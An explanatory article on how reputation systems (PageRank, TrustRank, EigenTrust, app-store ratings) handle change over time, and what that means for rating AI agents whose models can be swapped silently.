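# Reputation systems for AI models and agents that change over time

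## What a reputation system does, and what changes when it rates AI

A reputation system collects evidence of past behaviour, turns it into a score or ranking, and publishes the result to help strangers choose. On eBay, buyers rate sellers after a sale, and the seller's tally appears beside the account name. App stores show star ratings, and PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, ranks web pages by the links that point to them. Similar systems now rate the AI models behind chatbots, as well as AI agents, which are models combined with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps.

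Suppose a company's software is choosing between two AI agents to extract the totals from a few thousand scanned invoices. Both charge the same price, and the software has no history with either. It has only their scores, which show that customers accepted 100% of Agent A's past jobs and 94% of Agent B's. It chooses A, which may be a mistake because A's score is based on 10 jobs and B's on 1,000.

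Programs already spend money in roughly this way. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted about 66 million payments between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that builds payment into ordinary web requests. The median payment was one cent. Anyone can offer a service in such a market and describe it however they like, and a one-cent payment is too small to justify calling a reference or hiring a lawyer.

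### The four parts

A reputation system has four parts: a rated entity, evidence about it, a rule that combines the evidence, and a decision that someone makes using the result. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) also separates the formula for a score from the computation that carries it out and the channel that distributes the score. These distinctions matter most to engineers who build networks without a central operator.

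The rated entity is the exact thing a score belongs to. An eBay score belongs to an account, so it stays with the account even if a different person starts using it. A score for "Agent B" could belong to a registered name, the company that runs the agent, the model inside it, or one dated version of that model with one set of tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can also run the same agent as many separate instances, each with its own context. A thousand ratings for B may therefore describe a thousand instances that never shared any information.

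Evidence can come from people, as star ratings do, or from automatic observation, such as whether a job finished and how long it took. A designer also has to choose whether to accept positive reports, negative reports or both. As Hoffman and colleagues observe, nobody can slander a rival in a system that accepts only positive reports. However, honest customers also can't use such a system to warn each other about a bad job.

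The simplest rule counts each good report as +1 and each bad one as −1 and adds them up. A sum favours long service, so a mediocre seller with thousands of sales can outrank an excellent one with fifty. An average has the opposite fault, which is what misled the software above. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, keep the two quantities apart: a reputation has a level, and it has a maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind that level. One common way to combine them is to start every entity from a prior, a score assumed before there is any evidence. If the prior amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimate after *s* successes in *n* jobs is

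(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Agent A then scores 11/12, or 91.7%, and Agent B scores 941/1,002, or 93.9%. The ranking has reversed without any new evidence.

Some rules give each agent one score that everyone sees, while others give an answer that depends on who is asking. For example, Ramji and colleagues' method starts from the sellers that a buyer already pays and works outwards to sellers that those sellers' other customers use. Any rule has to be both informative and hard to manipulate, because neither property is worth much alone. A system that gave every agent the same fixed score would be impossible to cheat but useless.

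The decision comes last, and it determines how good the other parts need to be. A 94% record may be ample for invoices if a clerk checks the totals afterwards, but far too low for an agent that sends payments by itself. Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. They also separate reputation, a general opinion, from trust, one party's confidence in another for a given purpose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that a client also consider the agent's present condition, including its current load and remaining computing resources, since an agent with an excellent record can still be too busy to do the work.

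### Benchmarks, certificates and popularity

People often use benchmarks for the same purpose. A benchmark gives many models the same fixed set of questions or tasks and compares their scores. This makes it fair and repeatable in a way that customer ratings are not, since Agent B's customers may have brought harder invoices. But a benchmark covers only the tasks its designers thought of when they wrote it, which can differ from real work, and Reid and colleagues warn that its results lose validity as the environment around the agents changes. A reputation system can use benchmark results as one kind of evidence and keep collecting more after the test is over.

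A certificate records that an examiner inspected an agent on a particular date and found that it met a standard. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts this kind of pass-or-fail verdict with a continuous, graded signal that compares what an agent declares about itself with what observers see it do. Unlike ratings, a certificate can establish facts that customers cannot observe, such as which version of a model the agent is running, but it cannot reflect anything that happens after the inspection.

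Popularity is a count of use. It is easy to collect but a poor guide to quality, because people also choose things that are inexpensive, heavily advertised or already installed. It is also easy to fake where anyone can open an account. Ramji and colleagues describe how a seller can fund several wallets, pay itself from each of them, and lose only the transaction fees. Popularity and reputation overlap, though. A customer who comes back and pays again provides some evidence about the service, and Ramji and colleagues build their scores entirely from such payments.

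### Newcomers and false names

All reputation systems share three problems that come from the way names work online. The first is cold start, the problem of ranking a newcomer that has no record. An agent that registered this morning has no score, so nobody hires it, and it still has no score next week. Assigning it an arbitrary score doesn't solve the problem. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) explains that a high starting score lets in malicious newcomers, while a low one makes the system treat honest newcomers as threats.

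In a Sybil attack, one party manipulates a system through many false identities. Agent A's operator could open ten customer accounts, hire A once through each, and accept the work every time, which would explain the perfect score. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified person or organisation so that a system can disregard ten endorsements from one source, but this works only where identities have been verified.

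Whitewashing means replacing an identity that has a bad reputation with a new one. For example, after an agent botches several jobs, its operator might close its account and register the same agent under another name the next day. The less it costs to start again, the weaker the threat of a bad score. Gatta and colleagues describe an operator who weighs the future business that a good record will bring against what one betrayal would yield now, minus the cost of starting again. A good record gives the operator more to lose, but it also makes betrayal more profitable because customers entrust larger sums to the agent.

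The standard defence against whitewashing is to distrust newcomers, which makes cold start worse. If new names were treated well, anyone with a bad record would have a reason to take one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a convention under which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned a reputation. This convention can sustain cooperation, but honest newcomers are treated poorly too.

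### Models, agents and harnesses

To understand the difficulty that AI adds, one has to know what an agent consists of. An agent is built around a model. In most current agents this is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to reply to whatever text it receives. A model alone can only produce output, so it cannot open a file or send an email.

The harness is the software around the model that manages its instructions, tools and memory. When the model outputs a request to open an invoice, for example, the harness opens the file and returns the contents as new input. The model then produces the next step, and this continues until the task is finished or something stops it. Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop of planning, acting and observing, which excludes a chatbot that answers one question and waits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,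 describes its programming tool, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Reid and colleagues use a separate term, scaffold, for added tools and memory, but many people count these as part of the harness.

An agent is thus made up of parts, and its operator can replace them one at a time while keeping the agent's name the same.

### Three ways to differ from the system that earned the score

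An announced new version is the easiest change to see. When a developer releases a successor under a new name, number or date, anyone who looks can tell that the old ratings describe an earlier version, but not how much the behaviour has changed.

A silent change alters behaviour without altering the name or version label. The company that hosts a model might retrain it, or revise the instructions it receives before each conversation, and new ratings would still be added to the old ones. A change can also be silent to customers when the operator knows about it. Operators routinely swap the model inside an agent, perhaps without customers knowing, then reload the same role description, memories and rules and expect to get the same agent. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) questions that expectation.

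The remaining possibility is a new setting, where the model stays the same but the task, the harness, or the provider (the company whose computers run the model) changes. Agent B may have earned its 94% on typed invoices in English and now face handwritten ones in Polish. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes separate reputations for different types of task because an agent may be good at reviewing code and bad at creative writing. A different harness gives the same model different tools and instructions. Several providers may offer the same openly available model under the same name but configure it differently.

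Web pages and apps change too. The owner of a much-linked page can rewrite it overnight or sell the address, and an app that earned five stars can fill with advertisements at the next update. AI differs in how quickly, how visibly and how much it can change. An operator may be able to replace an agent's model by editing one line of configuration, and do so again the following week.

The replacement is also hard to detect. Anyone who saved a web page can compare it with the current version, but a hosted model runs on someone else's machines, and customers see only its answers. Those answers vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed, so Kang and colleagues count a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. A customer with only a dozen invoices can't make that comparison.

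An app update often changes a few functions, while a new model can change an agent's behaviour on every task at once, and in different directions. Reid and colleagues describe these agents' abilities as jagged, meaning high in one field and low in another, so an improvement in one field is weak evidence of improvement in others.

Suppose Agent B's operator changed its model two weeks ago. The old model did 960 of the 1,000 jobs, and customers accepted 906 of them. The new one has done 40, and customers accepted 34. If the system discards the old ratings (a reset), B's estimate by the formula above drops to 35/42, or 83.3%, and A wins the contract instead. If each old job counts as half a job, B's estimate is 93.5% and it keeps its lead. B stays ahead as long as an old job counts for more than about 13% of a new one. Systems with decay apply this kind of discount by age, giving older evidence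 steadily less weight.

The ratings alone are not enough to set that weight, the carry-over. The right value depends on how similar the new model is to the old one at reading invoices, and forty jobs provide little evidence of that. It also depends on how operators will respond to the rule. If every update resets the ratings, the operator of a failing agent can whitewash its record by issuing a "new version". But if old ratings always count in full, an operator can build a good record with an expensive model, switch to a cheaper one, and keep getting business because of the first model's ratings.

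## PageRank: ranking web pages by their links

PageRank scores a web page by the links that point to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that scores highly. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page presented it in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) as part of Google, then a Stanford prototype that covered 24 million pages. Existing search engines mostly matched words and returned many junk results. Brin and Page found that in November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for a search of its own name.

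PageRank gives old evidence full weight for as long as it exists. A link that someone added years ago and then forgot counts as much as an identical link added this morning.

### The random surfer

Brin and Page explain the score by imagining a "random surfer" who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links at random, never pressing the back button. Now and then the surfer gets bored and jumps to another random page. A page's PageRank is the probability that the surfer is on that page.

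Suppose the web has *N* pages, and at each step the surfer follows a link with probability *d* or jumps with probability 1 − *d*. If pages *T*₁ to *Tₙ* link to page *P*, and *L*(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, then

PR(*P*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/*L*(*T*₁) + … + PR(*Tₙ*)/*L*(*Tₙ*)].

Brin and Page usually set *d*, the damping factor, to 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among its links, so a link from a page with three links is worth more than one from an equally important page with three hundred. (The formula they printed lacks the division by *N*, which makes the scores add up to *N*, although their text gives the total as one. The text also describes *d* as the chance of getting bored, which in the formula is 1 − *d*.)

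Without the jumps, two pages that linked only to each other would collect score from any page that linked to either of them and never pass it on to other pages.

The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores. A computer therefore starts with a guess, applies the formula to every page, and repeats the process with the new scores until they settle. Each round multiplies the list of scores by the same matrix. In a companion report, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), Page, Brin and two Stanford colleagues needed about 52 rounds for 322 million links. Half as many links still took about 45 rounds, so the method could handle a much larger web.

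In an example web of three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page starts with a score of 1/3. In the first round, C receives half of A's score and all of B's, so its new score is 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.333) = 0.475.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
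| 13 | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

After round 13 the scores no longer change in the first three decimal places. C comes first because both of the other pages link to it. A and B have one incoming link each, so counting links would tie them, but A ranks above B because its link comes from C, the top page, which links to nothing else.

### When the page changes and the links don't

Now suppose C's owner replaces the page's text with nonsense. C's score stays at 0.397 because the formula doesn't take a page's content into account. C's link to A also still contributes 0.338 of A's 0.388.

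Rerunning the calculation gives the same scores until someone edits a link. If B's owner notices the change and links to A instead, C's score falls to 0.257. If A's owner then removes the link to C, C's score drops to 0.05, the lowest possible score in a web of three pages. But neither owner has much reason to check old links.

This delay arose mainly because the scores could only be as current as the links, which the people who maintained the pages had to update. Computing time mattered less, since even in 1998 the Stanford team could crawl its 24 million pages in about five days and recalculate every score in about five hours.

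PageRank in effect rates an address, and whatever appears at that address inherits the score. Brin and Page note that their search engine could even return a page that had never existed, as long as other pages linked to it, because the engine also indexed the text of links.

### Why links were good evidence

The early evidence that PageRank improved search was mostly informal, and Page and Brin did not carry out a full user study. They built a simple engine that searched only the titles of 16 million pages and sorted the matches by PageRank. A search for "University" produced a list of leading universities, while AltaVista, a popular search engine of the time, returned what looked like random pages. A crawl of Stanford's web pages provided a better test. When the crawler had seen only part of the network, PageRank predicted the pages' final link counts better than their link counts at that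 point did.

One reason this worked is that links are public. A crawler can collect them without surveying anyone, and they come from people other than the page's author, who might claim the page is excellent. However, public links reflect only what people are willing to endorse openly. When the Stanford team compared PageRank with browsing records, pornographic sites had heavy traffic but generally low scores. The team thought this was because people did not want to link to such sites from their own pages.

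A link was also some evidence of a page's importance, because getting one took effort or money. For a page to score well, its owner had to persuade the owner of one important page, or the owners of many unimportant ones, to link to it. Someone could buy links on important sites, but *The PageRank Citation Ranking* treats this as a minor threat because it "costs money". That was too optimistic, because a simple program can create huge numbers of pages, as the same report warns, and links from those pages cost almost nothing.

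The remaining assumption is that content changes slowly. A university's home page will probably still be about the same university next year, so a year-old link to it remains useful evidence. A year-old link to an AI agent is much weaker evidence if the operator replaced the agent's model last week.

### Age bias

Even if no page ever changed, PageRank could treat old and new pages unequally. A new page has had little time to attract links, and in 1998 the web was doubling in size in under a year, so most pages were new.

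*Ranking nodes in growing networks* (Mariani, Medo and Zhang, 2015) found that PageRank can be biased towards either old or new pages, depending on how quickly pages stop attracting new links compared with how quickly they stop making them. Scientific papers are an extreme case, because a paper makes all its citations when it is published. New papers can cite old ones but not the reverse, so a random surfer who follows citations keeps moving back in time, and old papers score too high. In a network where old pages keep adding links, mostly to recent pages, the surfer drifts towards the newest pages, and those score too high instead.

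The researchers measured this in about 450,000 physics papers published by the American Physical Society from 1893 to 2009. To estimate each paper's quality, they compared its share of new citations in each period with its share of all earlier ones. A paper that has 1% of all earlier citations and receives 2% of the new ones scores 2 for that period, because it received twice the share expected from its earlier citations. The sum of a paper's scores is its "total relevance". PageRank's correlation with total relevance was 0.19, while a plain citation count's was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match.

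Total relevance is calculated from incoming citations, which probably favours the plain count. But Mariani and colleagues also simulated networks of 10,000 pages in which they set the quality of each page themselves. PageRank did worse than the count at every setting they tried, and came close only when pages stopped attracting links at about the same rate as they stopped making them. They then built a simulation that suited PageRank better, in which good pages tended to link to other good pages. There, PageRank did better than the count when the two rates were similar, but still did worse when they were far apart.

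Real data from Digg, a news-sharing site whose users followed one another, fit this pattern. The two rates were closer there than in physics, and PageRank did almost as well as the count. The study did not measure the rates on the web, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in web search.

Mariani and colleagues blame the algorithm for being static, since it uses the finished network and ignores the order in which it grew. One correction they discuss is CiteRank, a variant of PageRank that models how readers move through a citation network and accounts for time. Another is to rank directly by total relevance. They also suggest testing PageRank before adopting it, by measuring the two rates in the real network, simulating a network with the same rates, and checking whether PageRank can recover the quality assigned in the simulation. All of this requires the date of each link, which many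 datasets lack.

These corrections deal with the age of links and would only partly help with page C. Ranking by recent relevance would lower C's rank after the change even if A and B never removed their links, but only once C stopped attracting new ones.

### Link spam and trusted seeds

The random jumps also let spammers mount a Sybil attack with web pages as the false identities, because every page gets a small score of 0.15/*N* even if nothing links to it. Suppose a spammer creates 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to a target page. Each one passes on 0.85 × 0.15/*N*, and the target's score rises from 0.15/*N* to 12.9/*N*, nearly 13 times the average. If the target links back to all 100 pages and nowhere else, its score reaches about 46 times the average.

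Spammers can also attract genuine links. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contain hidden links to spam. People link to the documentation, and the hidden links pass some of the resulting score to the spam. Other spammers post links on unmoderated message boards.

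Gyöngyi and colleagues propose a remedy called TrustRank, in which the bored surfer jumps only to seeds, a small set of sites that a human expert has checked. Each of the *S* seeds receives (1 − *d*)/*S* from these jumps, and every other site receives nothing from them. The spammer's 100 pages then have no score to pass on unless a chain of links leads to them from a seed. The method relies on good sites seldom linking to bad ones. Trust also weakens with distance from the seeds, because each site splits its score among its links and damping removes another 15%.

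Brin and Page had already seen that restricting the jumps could make manipulation much harder. In one experiment, they made the home page of the computer scientist John McCarthy the only destination, and pages related to computer science rose in the ranking. The choice of destinations therefore also affects whose interests the scores reflect.

Gyöngyi and colleagues chose their seeds from 31 million sites in AltaVista's August 2003 index. They looked first for sites whose links led, directly or indirectly, to many others. After dropping those that no major web directory listed, they examined 1,250 by hand and kept 178. They accepted only sites controlled by an identifiable institution, such as a university, a government body or a company, because the content of these sites seemed less likely to deteriorate over time.

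To test the method, they sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score, and sampled 50 sites from each group. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second group were spam, even though only 86 sites ranked above that group. In the ninth and tenth groups, 50% were spam. When they used TrustRank to form groups of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam. Gyöngyi judged the sites himself after watching professional spam hunters work, and the team acknowledges that this could have biased the results.

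The sample of 1,000 also included real sites like page C. Gyöngyi found 56 empty and could not reach another 96, yet all of them had PageRank scores.

TrustRank puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a good site scores zero unless it is a seed or can be reached from one by following links. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links. A single mistaken link from a trusted site may also give a spam site a high score.

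### EigenTrust: from pages to conduct

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) adapted PageRank to rate peers, the computers in a file-sharing network. Anyone could offer files in these networks under a pseudonym, and some peers answered almost every request with a decoy. EigenTrust replaces links with peers' direct experience of each other's behavior.

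Each peer takes the number of satisfactory downloads it has had from another peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It changes any negative balance to zero, then divides each balance by the total so that its opinions add up to one. This last step, normalising, stops a malicious peer from giving its friends arbitrarily high ratings. The network then weights each peer's opinions by that peer's own trust score. The definition is circular, as in PageRank, and repeated multiplication solves it in the same way:

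*t*(new) = (1 − *a*) × *M*ᵀ*t* + *a* × *p*.

Here *t* is the list of trust scores and *M* is the table of normalised opinions, with a row for each rater. The ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns so that the calculation adds up the opinions about each peer. The list *p* divides a fixed share of trust, *a*, among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network designers' own. These peers play the same role as TrustRank's seeds, and Kamvar and colleagues stress that the method doesn't protect the network properly if one of them joins a malicious group.

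They also admit that normalising loses information. Suppose a peer has downloaded 100 files from X, of which 51 were good and 49 bad, and has no positive balance with anyone else. X's balance is only +2, but after normalising, the peer gives X a score of 1.0. Another peer that has received 100 good files from Y and dealt with nobody else also gives Y 1.0. The score doesn't show whether a peer was good or only less bad than the others the rater had tried. A score of zero can also mean either bad experiences or no experience. A company that lets an AI agent process invoices unchecked needs to know the agent's actual error rate as well as its rank.

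EigenTrust's basic formula also gives old ratings as much weight as new ones. A peer that had sent someone 500 good files would have to send that person 500 bad ones before the balance returned to zero. Kamvar and colleagues compare their ratings to eBay's, but eBay at the time added up only ratings from the last six months. They suggest letting peers combine the global score with their own experience, so that a peer can avoid a supplier that treats it badly but serves everyone else well.

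Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 63 honest peers and added malicious ones until they made up as much as 70% of the total. When the malicious peers acted independently, about 10% of downloads were bad, mostly because of honest peers' mistakes. This result assumes that the network calculates the scores correctly. In the secure version of EigenTrust, several peers calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group with more than 40% of the network could influence the outcome. The researchers think such a group is unlikely except in a Sybil attack, and that making the network harder to join would discourage one.

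When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring peer available, one peer ended up serving almost every request it could answer. The same feedback between rank and traffic occurs in recommendation feeds. The team therefore had peers choose at random, with better odds for higher scores, and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero. This let newcomers build a record without noticeably increasing the number of bad downloads. The method can work wherever some parties vouch for others, and AgentRank-UC later adapted it to calls between AI agents.

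### Link analysis in web search now

Google still uses PageRank, but as one signal among many. In the guide to its ranking systems, Google includes PageRank among the core systems and says that how it works "has evolved a lot". In a call with an expert witness in the US government's antitrust case against the company, Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim described PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source", according to notes that became a court exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). That sounds closer to TrustRank than to the original random surfer, although the notes don't explain the calculation.

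PageRank feeds into a score for page quality, which is largely the same whatever the user searches for. Google separately judges how relevant a page is to the query. This judgment also uses the links that point to the page, along with the words on it and how long past users stayed after clicking.

Links alone were too easy to exploit. Another exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describes how advertisers built "content farms", large sites full of useless pages, to attract search traffic. One of Google's signals judged quality partly by the number of incoming links, and engineers had to develop new signals to promote better content. In 2012, Google introduced Penguin, a system to combat link spam, and later made it part of core ranking.

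Some newer signals deal with time more directly. Navboost, which measures how often users click on a page for a given query, uses only the latest 13 months of data. Google's freshness systems favour recent pages when a query calls for them. For example, a search for "earthquake" normally returns advice on preparation, but may return news if an earthquake has just happened.

PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports that the court's September 2025 opinion treats PageRank as only one element of the quality score. Most of the quality signal comes from the page itself, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *Court Documents On Google Search Index, Spam Score, PageRank & Glue*. Search Engine Roundtable cautions that these documents may not describe how search works today. If they do, Google could lower C's ranking after it next crawls C,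 even if A and B never changed their links.

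## App-store ratings: whether an update should erase the score

PageRank does not account for when a page changes. An app store could do better, because developers submit each new version under a new number, and the store can then decide what to do with the old ratings. For nearly a decade, Apple's App Store dropped them from the displayed score, while Google's store kept them all. Both companies later adopted policies between these two.

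In the App Store, which Apple opened in 2008, customers rated apps from one to five stars. Apple showed the current version's average in search results, in rankings and on the app's page. When the developer released an update, "No Ratings" replaced the average until five people had rated the new version. The score therefore described the version customers could download, and a developer who had launched a poor app could improve it and start afresh.

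Developers of well-rated apps disliked Apple's rule that every update reset an app's average rating. *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives* (Leyden, 2021) quotes one of them, Wil Shipley, who complained in 2014 that "we are actively discouraged from updating our apps" and feared that two or three unhappy early reviewers would sink a new release. The rule was still in force in January 2017, according to MacRumors (2017). That summer, Apple announced that developers could keep their rating when they released an update. Philip Schiller, who ran the store, said developers had been choosing between fixing bugs and keeping a 4.7, which he called "kind of stupid". The new rule took effect with iOS 11 on September 19, 2017.

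### A broken update under each rule

Suppose an app has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.6, and its developer ships a version that often crashes and earns an average of 2.0. After *n* new ratings, the lifetime average is

(10,000 × 4.6 + *n* × 2.0) / (10,000 + *n*).

The lifetime average falls to 4.0 after 3,000 new ratings, which takes a month at 100 ratings a day. If the developer then repairs the app and new ratings average 4.6 again, the lifetime average needs another 65,000 ratings to return to 4.5.

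| Ratings received | Lifetime average | Reset at each update |
|---|---|---|
| Broken version, 5 ratings | 4.6 | About 2.0 |
| Broken version, 400 ratings | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Broken version, 3,000 ratings | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Repaired version, 5 ratings | 4.0 | About 4.6 |
| Repaired version, 65,000 ratings | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The reset score is current, but it is based on only five ratings, so chance can easily distort it. If three-quarters of users give the broken version one star and the rest give it five, its first five ratings will average 3.4 or more about 10% of the time. If 90% of users give the repaired version five stars and the rest give it one, there is an 8% chance that at least two of its first five ratings will be one star, giving it a starting score of 3.4 or lower.

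Real lifetime averages changed about as slowly as the example suggests. Mojica Ruiz, Nagappan and colleagues (2016), in *An Examination of the Current Rating System used in Mobile App Stores*, followed 10,150 free apps on Google Play through 2011. Google displayed only the lifetime average, so the researchers calculated each version's rating from the change in the average and in the number of raters. When a version's rating fell by two stars, the displayed average lost a star in only 21% of cases. KakaoTalk, a messaging app, stayed at 4.5 from January 2011 to June 2012, although its version rating dropped by 1.54 at one update and rose by 1.44 at another. The method is approximate, because someone who rates an app today may still be using last month's version.

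Mojica Ruiz and colleagues worried that keeping an app's score across updates would discourage improvement, because the developer of a poorly rated app with many ratings could hardly raise its score. Shipley worried that erasing the score with each update would also discourage improvement. Which rule does more harm depends on how developers respond.

### What happened when Apple stopped the resets

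Leyden, an economist at Cornell University, used Apple's change of policy to find out. The resets under Apple's old rule should have discouraged updates only to apps whose rating was better than no rating. If customers prefer an unrated app to a two-star one, the prospect of a reset gives the two-star app's developer an extra reason to update.

The data contain 1.48 million weekly observations from the year before the change and the year after it. To exclude abandoned apps and hobby projects, Leyden kept only apps that averaged at least one rating a month and had spent at least four weeks, and at least a quarter of their time in the store, in the top 200 of a category's download or revenue list.

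Apple changed the rule for every app at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Leyden instead relied on the fact that a highly rated app loses more from a reset than a mediocre one. Leyden used a regression to estimate how an app's chance of being updated in a given week varied with its current rating, before and after the change, controlling for how often each app usually updated and for anything that affected its whole category that week. Before the change, each additional star was associated with a 1.65-percentage-point lower chance of an update. Afterwards, the difference was 0.58 points.

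Leyden concludes in the published version (*International Journal of Industrial Organization*, 2025) that updating rose by about 35%, from roughly one update every seven weeks to one every five and a half. The working paper, revised in 2023, put the rise at 33%. For that estimate, Leyden multiplied the change of 1.07 percentage points per star by an average rating of about 4 to get 4.3 percentage points, then compared this with the 12.7% of weeks in which apps had received updates before.

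That calculation assumes that the policy had no effect on an app with a rating of zero, which no app can have. The unadjusted figures in the working paper show a much smaller rise of about 6%, with apps updated in 12.7% of weeks before the change and 13.5% after it. Other trends may have been reducing updates, but the regression can't separate them from a policy effect common to all apps. It is better evidence that developers of highly rated apps became more willing to update, relative to others, than that updating as a whole rose by a third.

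The timing suggests that the policy was responsible. In month-by-month estimates, the relationship shifted as soon as developers could keep their ratings and stayed that way for the following year. The result was almost the same after excluding the months from the announcement to the end of September, when developers might have held updates back because they knew the change was coming.

The response was largest among highly rated apps and among apps outside the top quarter by downloads, whose developers presumably depended more on their ratings. Leyden's example is Ulysses, a niche word processor that needs a good score to attract customers in a way that Microsoft Word does not. The published study also finds a larger response among apps that would have taken longer to collect new ratings. The evidence for this was weaker in the working paper, where the difference was small and disappeared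 when the summer of 2017 was excluded. The effect was largest for medical apps, games and navigation apps, and Leyden found no clear effect for books, entertainment, news, reference or travel apps.

Average ratings and the number of new ratings rose after the change, which Leyden takes as evidence that apps got better and attracted more users. The ratings are weaker evidence than the update counts. Developers could now keep good scores and discard bad ones, which would raise the displayed average even if no app improved. Apple was also changing its rules that year on when apps could ask for ratings.

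It is also unclear how much work the old policy prevented. Developers might have written the same improvements and released them in fewer, larger updates. In that case, small updates should have become a larger share of the total after 2017. Their share rose when Leyden classified updates by version number, but did not clearly rise when a program classified them from release notes. The working paper therefore calls the evidence for lost work suggestive.

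The design also can't show whether resets had encouraged developers of poor apps to update them, because those developers could still choose a reset under the new rule. Nor did Leyden measure the total effect on customers, which would have to include any new apps that entered the store because established rivals kept losing their scores.

### Who gains from a reset

In *The Fate of the App*, Gutt, Neumann and colleagues (2020) measured how rating resets affect demand. The most useful cases are updates that developers had to make because Apple had released a new operating system. After these updates, demand rose sharply for apps with a poor reputation and fell sharply for apps with a good one, and the losses lasted longer than the gains. When developers chose the timing, the effect on demand no longer differed between the two groups.

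*The App Updating Conundrum* (Gutt, Neumann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier conference paper by the same team, found that an update's effect on an app's later performance also depended on the type of update. The effects differed between updates that added features and routine maintenance, and between updates that developers chose and those that Apple's platform drove. The harm from a reset therefore varies by update, so a store has no single figure to weigh against the benefit of a current score.

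*When to Be Agile*, a study in *Management Science*, models how app makers weigh ratings against development time and other costs. It estimates that updating quickly in response to feedback raises a firm's payoff by 20% to 80%, and that partial flexibility often provides most of that gain. Firms don't always update quickly where it would benefit them most. The study also estimates that a better way of displaying ratings could raise average user satisfaction in an app category by as much as 22%. This figure comes from the model, not from a trial in a store, but it suggests that the way ratings are displayed affects the quality of the apps as well as what customers know about them.

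Apple now lets the developer decide whether to reset an app's rating, but the developer must choose before releasing the new version. A developer who unknowingly ships a broken update to a 4.6-star app has no reason to reset the rating, so customers go on seeing the old score. The developer of a two-star app has a strong incentive to reset it, because that whitewashes the app's reputation without changing its name.

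Resetting an app's score on Apple's store has some drawbacks. According to Apple's *Reset an app summary rating*, the store displays a message about the reset until enough customers have rated the new version, and the developer can't restore the old score. The reset also applies in every country, even though each country has its own score. Written reviews stay on the page. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises developers to use resets "sparingly", because having few ratings may put customers off. Apple's *View ratings and reviews* explains that if the developer never resets, the score counts every rating since September 19, 2017, which produces the slow-moving lifetime average that the original policy avoided.

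### Giving recent ratings more weight

Google made this decision for developers. *I/O 2019* (Glick, 2019) announced in May that Google Play would replace its lifetime average with one that gave more weight to recent ratings. Glick explained that many developers wanted a rating that reflected "a more current version of your app, not what it was years ago". Customers saw the new scores from August.

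Android Police's *Google will recalculate all Play Store review scores this summer* (2019) noted that Google hadn't disclosed the exact weights, which make a large difference. If each of the 10,000 old ratings in the example counted for a tenth of a new one, it would take 300 ratings of the broken version, instead of 3,000, to bring the score down to 4.0. The score would still reflect far more than five opinions. Reducing the weight of old ratings is a form of decay, which the rating service Cairn later applied to AI agents.

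Age is only a rough guide to whether a rating still applies. An app that hasn't changed for three years loses the benefit of old ratings that are still accurate, while a version released this morning inherits last week's ratings of different software. Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews* says that developers can see their average for each app version, so Google has the information to separate ratings by version, but the public score doesn't start over with a new one. Customers can rate an app only once, but they can change that rating at any time.

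Google also announced that phone users would see app ratings from their own country, and that people on tablets, Chromebooks and watches would later see ratings for their type of device (Android Developers Blog, 2021). An app that works well on a phone may be awkward on a tablet, even if its code hasn't changed. The same reasoning would support separate scores for an AI model in different harnesses, though each score would be based on fewer ratings.

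### Prompted reviews and inflated scores

Both a reset and a recency-weighted average depend on a steady supply of new ratings, and developers get many of these by asking users. Apple lets an app show its rating prompt up to three times in 365 days, and recommends asking when users are most likely to be satisfied, such as just after they finish a task or a game level. MacRumors reported in 2017 that an update would not allow more prompts. A developer who updates every seven weeks therefore can't use the prompt to ask the same person about every version.

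The timing of a request for ratings can raise an app's score without any change in the app. Suppose 70% of an app's users would give it five stars and 30% would give it one, for an average of 3.8. If the developer asks only people who have just completed a task, 90% of them might give it five stars and 10% one star, which would raise the average to 4.6.

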